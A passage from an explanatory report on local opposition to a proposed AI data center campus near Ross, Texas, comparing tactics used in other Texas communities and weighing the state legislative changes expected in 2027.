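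The opponents also had more substantial objections. Kathy Emmons, another council member, said that Microsoft would have to provide studies anyway and that the proposal was another version of a moratorium the council had already rejected. Her colleague Jeff White didn't think the city should treat a company differently because it had "deep pockets". Wolfe replied that a contract would hold Microsoft to its obligations for the 10 to 20 years it might take to build. He pointed to Cheyenne's 2018 agreement for Sweetgrass, another very large annexation.

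Wolfe's approach seems better suited to Ross, though White has a point about precedent. A project this large puts unusual burdens on its neighbors, and a city can base its conditions on those burdens rather than on the company's wealth. Microsoft had also said it was open to discussions, so Cheyenne may have given up concessions it could have won.

At Wolfe's price per acre, Infrakey would owe about $7.4 million for its 520 acres, close to the $8 million example for lost home values. Acreage is a crude way to set a payment, but a developer spending billions on a campus could probably afford one this size.

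Texas cities can win concessions as well. Taylor Press' *City approves Project Comal* reported that a city council approved a 210-acre data center campus after the developer, KDC, made several concessions. Critics had wanted stronger rules for all the planned data centers first. KDC said the approval let it start deciding who the tenant might be. City approval can therefore be worth a lot to a developer that has no tenant yet, which gives the city bargaining power.

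Lacy Lakeview could refuse to begin the annexation until Infrakey had signed an agreement with Ross and the nearby homeowners, and CoreWeave could guarantee the payments if it signed a lease. Wilson could then show that the partnership would protect Ross, and Jaska's neighbors could decide whether the terms were good enough.

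## What have opponents done, and what has worked elsewhere?

People around Ross haven't stopped the data center, but they have made it a central issue in local politics, and one of their allies now sits on Lacy Lakeview's council. Elsewhere, opponents have done best when they persuaded someone with the legal power to refuse what a developer needed, such as land or water. Even then, developers have often sued.

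### How the campaign formed

Neighbors began organizing almost as soon as they learned of the project in November 2025, according to The Waco Bridge. They started a Facebook group and a website, and some put up "NO data centers" signs across the road from the site. They also began holding Sunday strategy meetings at the Ross Volunteer Fire Department, where attendance has often exceeded the town's population. One meeting in March 2026 drew more than 350 people, including those who joined online, The Baylor Lariat reported.

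In November, Wilson said he had no plans for a public session, but he answered neighbors' questions at a meeting in Ross on 7 December 2025, two days before his council voted on the memorandum of understanding (MOU). Singh also came to a meeting that month, but Mynarcik told the Lariat in March that she hadn't heard from him since. She said the websites where residents could send in questions had disappeared and nobody answered the company's phone numbers.

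More than 100 people went to the council meeting on 9 December, in a room that holds 53. KWBU reported that someone shouted "We came to speak!" after the council voted without hearing from the public. Police later removed an audience member who kept interrupting Wilson's closing speech.

The council may have broken the law by voting before it let the public speak. The Texas Open Meetings Act generally requires a city council to let people speak about an agenda item before or while it considers the item. Someone with an interest in the matter can ask a court to reverse a vote that broke this rule. No published report mentions such a challenge, and it would achieve little because the MOU is nonbinding and the council could vote again. The rule would matter much more for a vote on a binding contract.

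The rule doesn't help if a project isn't on the agenda. In Lufkin, East Texas, residents who opposed tax abatements for a data center at a local mill rallied before a council meeting in May 2026. The council wouldn't let them speak about the project because it wasn't on that day's agenda, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

#### The petitions

The online petition against Infrakey had more than 1,900 signatures by mid-December 2025, according to KWBU, and about 3,000 by February 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. The later count is about 15 times the population of Ross, but the petition has no legal force, and it's unclear how many signers live nearby because anyone can sign it.

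Opponents have separately petitioned McLennan County to refuse Infrakey any tax abatement. The county commissioners don't appear to have voted on the request, but Rick Tullis opposes abatements for the project, which is promising for the campaign.

Refusing the tax break probably wouldn't stop the project by itself. If the county's tax rate were 35 cents per $100, for example, a campus worth $10 billion would owe the county $35 million a year. Waiving half of that for 10 years would save the owner $175 million, less than 2% of the project's cost. The loss could still matter if Infrakey were choosing between this site and a similar one in a county that offered the tax break.

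#### Protest and publicity

A rumor that Infrakey was touring the site prompted a protest there. Shauna Fenn, one of the organizers, told KXXV the opponents still hadn't received "any clear, concrete plans". The campaign has also drawn attention from outside Texas. Mynarcik said Josh Otten, a British YouTuber with more than a million subscribers, had visited Ross to prepare a video.

The publicity has probably affected politicians more than it has affected Infrakey. The Waco Bridge reported that all three Republican candidates in the March 2026 primary for the area's state senate seat cited the project as an example of residents being overpowered and kept uninformed. Curry often speaks at the Sunday meetings.

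### The May 2026 election

Most people who would live beside the data center couldn't vote in Lacy Lakeview's council election on 2 May 2026, because Ross is a separate town and Elm Mott is unincorporated. Mynarcik compared them to the American colonists, who objected to paying British taxes without representation, according to KXXV's *Data Centers Controversy* (2026). She is right that the seven-member council could make decisions about their air and noise without facing them at an election, but the comparison isn't exact, because Lacy Lakeview couldn't tax the neighbors unless it annexed their land too.

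Mynarcik asked Lacy Lakeview's voters to oppose the project on their neighbors' behalf. Four candidates were running for three seats, and any voter in the city could vote for any of them:

| Candidate | Position before the election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amy Gage | Against the project | Won a seat |
| Brenda Jameson, incumbent | Neutral, after voting for the MOU | Kept her seat |
| Natalie Lucero, incumbent | Neutral, after voting for the MOU | Kept her seat |
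| Richard Lednicky, incumbent | For the project, after voting for the MOU | Lost his seat |

Gage called the result a referendum on the project. That is partly fair, since she won by what The Waco Bridge called a strong margin and the only open supporter lost. But voters also reelected two people who had voted for the MOU. The result shows that openly supporting Infrakey was risky for a candidate, but not that most voters wanted the city to end the talks.

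The election made the council's next vote harder to predict. A binding contract would presumably need four of the seven votes. Gage opposes the project, and Cody Daniel voted against the MOU. Jameson and Lucero said they were neutral, and Jonathan Olvera told Goldman in June that he was undecided. If Gage and Daniel both voted no, opponents could block a contract by persuading two of those three. The other two members' positions are unclear.

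### The response to CoreWeave

Delahunty reported that residents were still opposing the project when CoreWeave announced its plans on 3 December 2026. Opponents don't appear to have published a detailed response in the next two days.

CoreWeave's arrival makes the project more likely to be built, but it may also help the campaign against it. The company has shareholders and customers who might not want to be involved in a local dispute, and it could choose another site much more easily than Infrakey could sell 520 acres and start again.

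The company has promised to be transparent, so the neighbors could ask to see its cooling design, a noise study and its expected water use on the hottest days, all before Lacy Lakeview or Waco signs a binding agreement.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in the United States in 2025, according to Data Center Watch, an initiative that tracks these disputes. Fortune (2026) reported its figures in May:

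| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects canceled | 6 | 25 | More than 20 |
| Projects blocked or stalled | Not given | At least 48 | Not given |
| Investment in blocked or stalled projects | Not given | $156 billion | Not given |

Miquel Vila, a political risk analyst at the research company 10a Labs, maintains the count. The 48 projects include some that were only delayed, so opponents stopped fewer than 48 for good. The $156 billion presumably comes from developers' announcements, which can be inflated or incomplete, as with Infrakey's two figures.

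It can also be hard to tell why a project failed. A developer that can't get power or financing may withdraw during a protest, and opponents may then get the credit. Without the total number of projects that faced opposition, the figures can't show how often campaigns succeed.

Still, an increase from six cancellations in a year to more than 20 in three months is too large to dismiss. Part of it may reflect the larger number of proposed projects, but opponents have also become better organized. Data Center Watch counted 188 local opposition groups in 40 states. No comparable count for Texas alone seems to be available.

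The industry has kept growing despite the opposition. In May, Moody's Ratings projected that six large companies, including CoreWeave, would invest $785 billion in 2026. Together, the projects that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025 were worth about a fifth of that.

### What has worked elsewhere?

The table lists the main tools that opponents and local governments have used.

| Tool | Who has the power | Example | Outcome |
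|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell land | The landowner | College Station, Texas | The city rejected the sale. |
| Refusing water | The utility, within limits | Hood County, Texas | The county revoked a project's approval, and the developer sued. |
| Moratorium | Cities, within limits; counties' authority is disputed | Hill County, Texas | The county approved a one-year pause in May 2026, and a developer sued. |
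| Zoning | A local government that can zone | Saline Township, Michigan | The township refused in 2025 but settled a lawsuit, and construction followed. |
| Delaying annexation | The city council | Cheyenne, Wyoming | The council waited from April to September 2026, then approved it. |
| Legal action by neighbors | People or cities with a legal claim | Keller, Texas | The neighbors got money and noise limits, but the project won approval in November 2026. |

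#### Moratoriums

In February 2026, Hood County's commissioners twice voted three to two against a six-month moratorium on new industrial development, including data centers. The county would have used the time to study the effects.

On the day of the first vote, Paul Bettencourt, a state senator from Houston, wrote to the Texas attorney general asking for an investigation of any county that sought a moratorium. Bettencourt said counties had no constitutional authority to stop construction this way. Support for the proposal collapsed when the county's attorney told the commissioners about the letter, The Texas Tribune reported.

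The proposed moratorium could pass in 2027. County Judge Ron Massingill voted against it but didn't run for reelection. Mark Lowery, who was running unopposed to replace him, called himself "a solid no" on data centers. If Lowery supported a moratorium and the other four votes stayed the same, it would pass three to two, but the county's authority to impose one would still be in doubt.

Hill County, just north of McLennan County, took that risk on 12 May 2026, when its commissioners approved a one-year pause on new data centers in unincorporated areas, citing public health and safety. The Texas Tribune's *Economy* page described the vote as split and the moratorium as apparently the first in Texas. A developer then sued the county and its commissioners for $100 million.

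It's unclear where that lawsuit stands or whether the pause is still in force. If the pause lasts the full year, it will end in May 2027, several months after the Legislature returns. It could therefore succeed without permanently stopping a project, by delaying construction until the state has had a chance to change the law. But $100 million is a large sum for a rural county, and the threat alone may discourage other counties.

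Some counties have considered milder measures. In April, Coryell County, west of McLennan County, postponed a vote on a resolution that KXXV described as a ban. A commissioner said it was "not a law" but "a call to action" aimed at the state. Such a resolution is much safer for a county, but a developer can ignore it.

Residents of Lubbock, in West Texas, petitioned for an 18-month moratorium. Nearly 2,500 people had signed by late July 2026, The Texas Tribune reported. Unlike the petition against Infrakey, this one was meant to force the city council to vote on the proposal. If the council rejected it, the organizers could put it on the November ballot.

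Lubbock Mayor Mark McBrayer said the city council wouldn't support the proposed measure. It is unclear whether it reached the ballot. Even if voters had approved it, that might not have settled the matter, because Texas law limits when a city can pause development and for how long.

The dispute in Lubbock also shows how secrecy can provoke intense anger over a small decision. On 28 July, the council annexed 8 acres and rezoned another 52 for industry. Residents suspected a data center, and some threatened to recall city leaders. In *Data center fears meet with longtime zoning frustrations*, Burt (2026) connected their anger to a much older dispute over industrial zoning in the north and east of the city.

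The head of the local development agency said neither property would suit a data center, according to *Lubbock residents suspect annexed land is for a data center* (Lozano Carver, 2026). But hours after the meeting, a local news station revealed that the agency had approved a deal a month earlier for a small data center elsewhere in the city. Residents were right that officials hadn't told them everything, though they may have been wrong about the land.

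#### Stricter rules

After the moratorium failed, Hood County's commissioners tightened their development rules in March 2026. The new rules required developers to give more detail about water, energy and drainage. They also allowed buildings, parking lots and other structures to cover only 10% of a property, down from 50%.

The lower limit would be a serious obstacle for a campus like Infrakey's. It would allow only 52 acres of buildings and pavement on a 520-acre site. Mynarcik's 21 buildings "each the size of a Home Depot" would cover about 50 of those, leaving almost nothing for roads, parking lots and substations.

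Matt Long, who helped write Hood County's data center rules, said he wanted the rules to be strict enough "so none of them come". That statement could hurt the county in court, because a rule that protects a lake from runoff is easier to defend than one designed to keep out an unpopular industry. Trey Wilson, a real estate lawyer in San Antonio, told the Tribune that a government can't refuse a project just because it is controversial.

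Hood County has slowed some projects. It revoked its approval of Fort Spunky, an 862-acre campus that a local utility had refused to supply with water, and twice put off votes on two others covering 677 acres. Developers sued over both actions, and the cases were still pending in June 2026. But the largest project, the 2,100-acre Comanche Circle, received conditional approval in January. McLennan County probably couldn't copy these rules because it lacks the special watershed powers that Hood County claims.

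#### Zoning

In September 2025, Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center. Neither Ross nor McLennan County has the power to refuse a rezoning. The township's planning commission had objected to the noise, the demands on emergency services and the conflict with the township's plan to put development elsewhere. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, told Fortune (2026) that nobody on the township board wanted a data center there.

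The developer, Related Digital, sued. Michigan law generally bars a local government from using zoning to exclude a needed land use entirely, and the small township faced an expensive case that it might lose. It settled within weeks, and construction followed. The settlement allowed the campus, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, in return for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local causes.

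Zoning would still have put Ross in a better position by giving it a vote to bargain with, which it has never had. Saline Township lost control over whether the campus would be built, but voting no gave it something to bargain with.

#### Refusing land or water

A city that owns the proposed site can decline to sell it. College Station, southeast of Waco, did so after residents objected to a data center's use of water and electricity. The developer would have had to find its own power, but Mayor John Nichols said it would still draw on "somebody's electricity somewhere".

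McGregor, southwest of Waco, made the opposite choice in June 2026, when its council sold 499 acres for Project Merlin, a data center project worth more than $400 million, despite residents' concerns about water (Conroy, 2026, *McGregor city council approves land sale for data center project*). Both cities had the power to refuse, and the outcomes differed because opponents persuaded only one council to use it.

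Water can work in a similar way, as it did with Fort Spunky. In Harlingen, near the Mexican border, city officials said they couldn't intervene because a proposed data center site was outside the city. But the city-owned utility had water the developer wanted, and it agreed to supply more than 4.6 million gallons of treated wastewater a day.

Waco is in a similar position with Infrakey. Trey Wilson said a city utility generally has to offer service on reasonable terms but can impose conditions on a heavy user if supplies are short.

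#### Delaying annexation

Opponents in Cheyenne delayed a data center annexation but did not stop it. After a public backlash in April 2026, the city council unanimously postponed a decision on annexing Cox Ranch, a 1,260-acre data center site. It approved the annexation eight to two on 28 September, according to *Data Center Critics Angry As Cheyenne Council OKs Another Data Center Annexation* (Jackson, 2026).

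Five months could matter more to Infrakey, which hopes to have its first 300 megawatts of power by late 2027. If it is delayed, it could lose a tenant that has a deadline. But a delay also gives a developer time to solve its problems, so opponents would need to use that time to win over the council or the landowners along the corridor.

#### Recalls

Residents have also tried to remove officials. In Temple, organizers said in April 2026 that they had almost half the signatures needed to recall some council members. In September, the city was still considering tax breaks and another data center annexation, Williams reported.

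In Granbury, the main city in Hood County, more than 800 people signed a petition for a vote of no confidence in the city manager and city attorney, according to *Granbury residents submit ‘no confidence’ petition for city manager, city attorney* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026). On 28 September, dozens of residents walked out of a council meeting as city leaders objected to petitions for their removal, as reported in *Granbury residents stage walkout during city council meeting amid data center controversy* (Sentendrey and Freemon, 2026). Neither campaign appears to have removed anyone yet.

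#### Legal action by neighbors

The closest match to Ross's situation may be a dispute between two suburbs north of Fort Worth. Westlake was considering an 88-acre data center site near its border with Keller, whose residents would have heard the noise but couldn't vote in Westlake.

After months of legal fighting, Keller and a group of homeowners reached a settlement with nearly $2 million in payments and enforceable noise limits, according to The Dallas Focal's *Westlake Council to Vote on Data Center Deal* (2026). Westlake's council then approved the project 5–0 on 12 November, The Dallas Focal reported, but many people in Keller were still furious.

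The neighbors got limits they could enforce, which nobody has offered Ross, but they didn't stop the data center. Keller is also much larger than Ross and can better afford a legal fight. Ross might not be able to make the same claims as Keller, since it's unclear what those were.

### What can Ross's residents do?

Ross's residents can't use zoning, recall Lacy Lakeview's council or force it to hold a public vote. Their most promising option is to persuade the people who can refuse Infrakey or Lacy Lakeview something they need:

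- **Landowners along the corridor** can refuse to join Lacy Lakeview. Neighbors could ask them to promise publicly that they won't, and could help pay for a lawyer to explain any offer.
- **Lacy Lakeview's council** could reject a binding contract if Gage and Daniel found two more votes. Lacy Lakeview residents who oppose the project have more influence here than anyone in Ross, and they may be able to force a public vote or a recall if their city's charter allows it.
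- **Waco's council** could refuse to share its sewage or insist on strict conditions.
- **McLennan County's commissioners**, whom Ross's residents help elect, could refuse a tax abatement, though the county would then lose its chance to attach conditions to one. They could also try a moratorium like Hill County's, but they would risk a similar lawsuit.

Texas law lets anyone request a local government's records, and The Waco Bridge got the engineering brief on the sewage plan this way. Residents could request Lacy Lakeview's letters and draft contracts with Infrakey, though the city might be able to withhold some of them. They can also comment on state permits, and people living closest to the site may be able to get a hearing.

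A lawsuit would be harder because Texas courts can order a business to stop or reduce a serious nuisance but are usually reluctant to block a nuisance that doesn't exist yet. The neighbors could prepare by paying an acoustics expert to measure the noise at their homes before construction starts. Those measurements would help them negotiate a noise limit, and they couldn't get them once the machines were running.

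## Could the state change the rules?

The Texas Legislature could give counties more power over data centers, set statewide limits on them or end their tax breaks. It meets on 12 January 2027, and 16 of the 31 people due to sit in the state Senate have signed on to a bill that would restrict data centers' water use and let the state regulate their noise. But the bill doesn't appear to let Ross or McLennan County reject a project, and Infrakey might avoid some new rules by filing plans before the rules take effect.

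### Why the decision belongs to the Legislature

The Legislature decides what counties can regulate, and a county that goes further risks a lawsuit. After a lawsuit, Hill County dropped its data center moratorium on 4 June 2026, about three weeks after approving it (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). The county adopted a checklist of requirements for developers instead.

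The Legislature meets for up to 140 days every other year, so the 2027 session should end by 31 May. Only the governor can call lawmakers back between sessions. At a hearing in July 2026, some lawmakers worried that more data centers would get large tax breaks or scarce water before the Legislature could pass a law, according to E&E News' *Texas data center critics push for special session*. Governor Greg Abbott did not call a special session.

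Even a popular bill would take months. The Texas constitution generally prevents lawmakers from passing bills in the first 60 days of a session unless the governor declares the subject an emergency. Most new laws take effect around 1 September, though a two-thirds vote in both chambers can make one take effect immediately. Infrakey hopes to have its first 300 megawatts of power by late 2027, so if it meets that schedule, the campus could be nearly ready when a new law took effect.

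### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won most of the top state offices in the elections, but Republicans kept the Senate and most of the local offices that matter to Ross.

| Office | Result |
|---|---|
| Governor | Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Abbott. |
| Lieutenant governor | Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat, defeated Dan Patrick. |
| Texas House | Democrats won control, by 83 seats to 67 if the early count held. |
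| Texas Senate | Republicans kept control. |
| State senator for the Waco area | David Cook, a Republican, won. |
| State representative for the Waco area | Pat Curry, a Republican, kept his seat. |
| McLennan County judge | Rick Tullis had no opponent. |

Hinojosa is the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990 (AP, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset*, 2026). Democrats held only 62 Texas House seats before the election (Downey, *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*, 2026). Senfronia Thompson, a Houston Democrat who has served since 1973, says she has the votes to become speaker (Guo, *Senfronia Thompson says she has votes to be Texas House speaker*, 2026).

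Any bill still has to pass the Republican Senate, so a strict bill that Democrats pass in the House could fail there. Goodwin will preside over the Senate, but Downey reported that Republicans were expected to consider new rules limiting her powers.

#### Could Hinojosa impose a moratorium herself?

Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the Legislature meets, but she won't take office until about 19 January, a week after the session starts. Only Abbott could impose one before then. As a candidate, she argued that he could do so by emergency executive order, according to Courier Texas' *Texas Democrats call for more data center accountability*.

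A governor probably doesn't have this power. A developer would probably argue in court that emergency orders are for disasters and that only the Legislature can halt a lawful industry. Once in office, Hinojosa would have clearer authority to declare data centers an emergency subject, which would let lawmakers vote on a bill in the first 60 days of the legislative session.

#### Did data centers decide the election?

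Data centers were an election issue, but it's hard to tell how many votes they changed. Before the election, *Data center backlash cracks rural Texas Republican wall* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026) examined whether enough angry rural Republicans would switch sides to affect the result. The Waco Bridge reported that Republican candidates around Waco lost many voters but mostly still won.

Some of that anger was close to Ross. Rena Schroeder, a lifelong Republican, lives near a planned data center for OpenAI's Stargate program. In March 2026, she asked a party meeting in Falls County, southeast of Waco, to support a ban. Other members insisted that she ask for regulation instead, and she left the party. The Texas Tribune reported her story in an article that The Gilmer Mirror, an East Texas newspaper, reprinted as *Texas Republicans have a data center problem* (2026). The Tribune found that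 nearly 60% of the data centers then planned or under construction were in districts that had voted for Donald Trump and elected a Republican to the Texas House.

The same article cites a March poll by Quinnipiac University in which 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. The poll was national, so it's a weak guide to what Texans think. The question was also about people's own communities, and someone could oppose a data center next door but, like Jaska, accept one somewhere else.

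### What Abbott asked data centers to do

Abbott had been one of the industry's most important supporters. In November 2025, he appeared with Google's chief executive to announce a $40 billion investment in Texas data centers. Seven months later, he sent state agencies a letter that *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down* (Martinez, 2026) described as a striking call for regulation.

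FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* lists what he wanted. New data centers would have to:

- add generating capacity to the state's power supply
- pay for their own infrastructure and connection to the grid
- use closed-loop cooling
- report their electricity and water use every year
- reduce their effects on neighbors, including noise.

Abbott also asked lawmakers to repeal the industry's sales tax exemptions.

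The letter didn't make these things law. In it, he told the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) and the grid operator, ERCOT, to send him recommendations by 17 July, and he planned to take several of his proposals to the Legislature (Megally, LeDoux and Ohlenforst, 2026, *Texas Takes Aim at Data Centers*). He then asked companies to follow his standards voluntarily.

Stack Infrastructure, Anthropic and Nightpeak Energy agreed in August. A caption that the Office of the Texas Governor published with that announcement also names Amazon, Lancium and Cipher Digital. Neither Infrakey nor CoreWeave is among the six. A promise from CoreWeave alone might not achieve much near Ross, because Infrakey would probably choose the cooling system and the location of the buildings.

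Voluntary promises are also hard for the state to enforce. Abbott leaves office in January, and Hinojosa could keep Abbott's standards, replace them or ask lawmakers to put them into law.

#### Abbott's donors

The Texas Tribune found that Abbott received $9 million from donors with ties to data centers while he was calling for regulation. About $4.9 million came from people and companies that develop, own or operate data centers, and the rest came from donors with indirect financial ties.

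The donations don't show that anyone bought a decision. Many large donors in Texas have interests in several industries, and Abbott's proposals became stricter during the campaign. E&E News' *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar* quotes him telling a crowd in East Texas, "We must prohibit them from building AI data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods." But he chose not to call the special session that could have passed such a ban before the election.

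The industry has also prepared for the next Legislature. Companies that own, run or rent space in data centers added at least 15 lobbyists between the 2023 and 2025 sessions, and AI-aligned political groups spent about $4.2 million in the 2026 Texas primaries. About 96% of that went to Republicans, who then lost the House and the governorship, so the money may have bought less influence than the donors expected.

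### Senate Bill 338

The most developed proposal so far is Senate Bill 338, which Charles Perry, a Republican from Lubbock, filed in November 2026. The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026) carries his announcement. The bill would apply to future data centers and would do the following:

- **Cooling:** A data center would have to use closed-loop cooling, something at least as water-efficient, or an alternative source such as brackish water, seawater or wastewater from oil and gas wells.
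- **Reporting:** Developers would disclose how much water they expected to need, and operators would report what they used each year.
- **Neighbors:** The PUC could set statewide standards for noise, light and buffer zones.
- **Tax abatements:** Local governments could waive tax on no more than half of a data center's market value.

A company that broke the rules on water or nuisances could lose state approvals, its connection to the grid and its local tax abatements. Those penalties would matter much more to a large campus than a $2,000 city fine.

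Perry and his 15 joint authors, who include Cook and one Democrat, Juan Hinojosa of McAllen, make up a bare majority of the Senate. Recent Senate rules have required five-ninths of the members present to bring up most bills, or 18 if everyone attends, so Perry may need two more votes. He should be able to find them among Democrats who want data center rules, unless they hold out for something stricter.

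#### What would it do about water?

The PUC told a Senate hearing in September that data centers with traditional evaporative cooling use about 3.8 times as much cooling water as those with closed-loop systems. If Infrakey's full campus would need about 11 million gallons a day with evaporative cooling, it would need about 2.9 million with a closed loop at that ratio. That is close to Draksharam's first estimate of "under 3 million" and above his later estimate of 2 million.

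The rule would need to define "closed-loop" precisely, because a closed-loop system can still use an evaporative tower. It's also unclear whether treated sewage would count as an alternative source. Perry's announcement doesn't list it, but its list may be incomplete. If it counts, Infrakey could evaporate millions of gallons of treated sewage and still comply.

The reporting rule would help even without a limit. Only 155 of the 377 data centers (41%) that the PUC surveyed answered its questions about water on time. Cities and water authorities can't plan well if most of the industry doesn't reply.

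#### What would it do for the neighbors?

A buffer zone could change Infrakey's plan considerably. If the 520 acres were a square, each side would be about 4,760 feet long. A 1,000-foot buffer inside the boundary would leave roughly 175 acres for buildings, or a third of the site. A 500-foot buffer would leave about 325 acres. The 21 planned buildings might still fit on 175 acres, but there would be little room for the roads, substations and storage ponds.

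The PUC would have to write the standards after the law passed, which could take a year or more, and it could choose weak ones. A strict water rule with a weak noise rule could make the campus louder, because dry coolers save water but need extra fans.

### Who would get to say no?

Perry's announcement doesn't mention giving cities or counties any new power to reject a data center. Cook came closer to proposing that in the Star-Telegram's *An era of unregulated data centers*. He said counties "basically have no authority" and proposed a uniform state process with "some limited local control", perhaps similar to the specific use permits that cities issue.

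A specific use permit is a city's approval for a landowner to put one piece of land to one particular use. The city holds a public hearing and can refuse the permit or attach conditions. A permit requirement for data centers could make Infrakey disclose its expected water and power use before the vote.

For Ross, it would matter most which government issued the permit. If McLennan County did, people in Ross and Elm Mott could vote out the commissioners who approved it. But if Lacy Lakeview annexed the site first, its council would presumably issue the permit, and the neighbors would be no better off than they are now. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving towns within a few miles their own hearing, or by requiring the county's consent before a city annexes land for a data center.

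Ramón Romero, a Fort Worth Democrat on one of the House committees studying data centers, would rather leave planning to cities. He told the Star-Telegram that counties lack the resources for it and that people outside city limits should learn more about the advantages of annexation. His view is close to Wilson's, and it shows that a Democratic House won't automatically side with Ross.

Developers strongly oppose giving counties control. Ryan Hughes is a managing partner of the company behind Comanche Circle, the largest project proposed in Hood County. He said investors can't commit to projects that take years if counties can turn limited powers into "ad hoc zoning regimes", and he asked for a clear statewide framework instead. His concern is reasonable because each of Texas's 254 counties could write different rules, but a statewide framework can still include a local vote.

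Tullis should take over as county judge in January and would then have one of five votes on any new county permit. The commissioners court had been all Republican, but in November a Democrat won a McLennan County office that appears to be a seat on that court.

### Who should pay for the grid?

Senate Bill 6 already makes large electricity users pay for their own grid connections. Abbott's letter and the alert by Megally and colleagues point to further changes, such as charging data centers for more of the wider transmission system or requiring them to supply their own power.

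These rules would protect people in Ross from paying for the campus through their electricity bills. But requiring developers to bring power could revive Infrakey's gas plant, since the planned solar panels and batteries couldn't meet the requirement. If the state lets developers meet it by paying for new generation elsewhere, neighbors could get lower bills without the gas plant's air pollution.

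### The sales tax exemption

Texas created its sales tax exemption for data centers in 2013, before the AI boom, and expanded it in 2015. A company that qualifies doesn't pay the state's 6.25% sales tax on equipment essential to a data center, such as cooling systems and emergency generators.

The state expected the exemption to cost $14.6 million for 2014–2015. It now projects $3.3 billion for 2028–2029, about 226 times as much. (The state comptroller's estimate of $3.2 billion, which Texas Observer's *When the AI Cloud Comes for Texas Water* reported, covers a slightly earlier two-year period.)

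The exemption can be worth more to one campus than any gift to a town. If equipping Infrakey's first 150 megawatts cost $4.6 billion and all of the equipment qualified, the buyer would save about $288 million, more than the $250 million a year that CoreWeave might pay in rent. The buyer would save again each time it replaced its servers while the exemption lasted.

#### The Senate's review

The Senate Finance Committee scheduled a hearing on the exemption for 27 July 2026. Its chair, Joan Huffman, a Houston Republican, told the Star-Telegram that the present course was unsustainable and that lawmakers hadn't expected it when they approved the exemption. She said the options were to limit or repeal the exemption.

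Huffman is a joint author of Senate Bill 338, but that bill deals with local abatements, so changing the state exemption would probably take separate legislation. The Texas constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, which Democrats will control. Hinojosa campaigned against the industry's tax breaks, and Abbott had also asked for repeal, so repeal may be one of the easier changes to pass.

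#### Would repeal drive data centers away?

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned that "regulatory uncertainty could lead to investment in other states over Texas." Many states offer similar exemptions, and $288 million is enough to make a company compare them. Huffman replied, in effect, that Texas has other attractions, including land, workers, cheap electricity and its own grid.

Both are probably partly right. Repeal would cost the industry a lot of money, but a company that needs hundreds of megawatts soon can't build wherever the tax is lowest. Lawmakers could also shrink the exemption and limit it to projects that meet standards on water, noise and jobs.

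Diorio's argument also depends on how much of the industry's tax revenue Texas would lose. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, reported on a study that projects $5.1 billion a year by 2028, with billions more going to tax breaks. The state exemption would cost about $1.65 billion a year by then. Local governments would collect roughly three times what the state gave up, but the state would bear the cost, and some of those data centers would have come without the exemption.

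If the state repealed the exemption, Lacy Lakeview wouldn't lose any property tax directly. The risk to the town is that CoreWeave might choose another state or buy fewer servers.

The coalition makes a similar argument about water and says that data centers use less than half a percent of the state's supply. That figure may be accurate, but it is of little use to Waco because a campus draws its water from one local system.

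### Would a new law reach Infrakey?

It depends partly on whether the new rule comes from the state or from a local government. Chapter 245 of the Texas Local Government Code protects projects from local rules that change after the developer has applied. It works like this:

1. A developer files its first permit application, or a development plan, with a city or county. The filing has to give fair notice of what the project is.
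2. The city or county must judge that application by the rules in force on the day the developer filed it.
3. The same rules apply to every later permit for the same project, even if the city or county has since adopted stricter ones.
4. The protection can expire if the developer makes no progress for five years.

The law exists because a developer could otherwise spend millions on a design that meets the rules, then lose the money if a council changed them halfway through. The drawback is that a company can keep the old rules by filing a fairly cheap application long before it's ready to build.

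There are exceptions. A city can generally still apply new zoning rules on how land is used, but not new limits on things like lot size and building size. New fees, flood protection rules and rules for connecting to utilities can also apply. The exception for utility connections could help Waco, which controls the sewers Infrakey wants to use.

#### Has Infrakey secured the present rules?

No published report mentions Infrakey submitting a plan or permit application to McLennan County. The company's petition to leave Waco's extraterritorial jurisdiction probably doesn't count as either, since it didn't ask for permission to build and didn't have to describe the project. The nonbinding memorandum with Lacy Lakeview is also unlikely to count.

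Infrakey could still file a plan with McLennan County before the Legislature acts. If lawmakers let counties require permits for data centers in 2027, that plan might exempt the campus. Other developers in Texas have the same reason to file before the session.

#### State rules are different

Chapter 245 limits cities, counties and other local bodies, but not the Legislature or state agencies such as the PUC. It therefore wouldn't protect Infrakey from statewide standards on noise or cooling. Lawmakers could also write an exception to the chapter.

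The Texas constitution bars retroactive laws, but not absolutely. In *Robinson v. Crown Cork & Seal* (2010), the Texas Supreme Court said judges should weigh the public interest in the law against the right it impairs and how severely it impairs that right. Infrakey hasn't announced that construction has begun on any data center, so it would have a weak case against a noise limit. Its case would be stronger if the state banned data centers it had already half built.

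| Possible change | Would it probably apply to Infrakey? |
|---|---|
| A county permit for data centers | Perhaps not, if Infrakey had already filed a plan with the county |
| Statewide rules on noise, buffers and cooling | Yes, if the law counted the campus as a future data center |
| A cap on local tax abatements | Yes, since no local government has announced one for the project |
| Repeal of the sales tax exemption | Yes for later purchases, unless lawmakers protected sites that had already qualified |

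The most important part of Senate Bill 338 for Ross could be its definition of a "future" data center. Infrakey's campus would almost certainly be covered if the term means any data center that hasn't connected to the grid when the law takes effect, but it could be exempt if the definition leaves out projects that have already applied for power.

Before lawmakers act, either Lacy Lakeview or Waco could refuse to sign a binding contract unless Infrakey agreed to meet any standards the state adopts in 2027 for new data centers.
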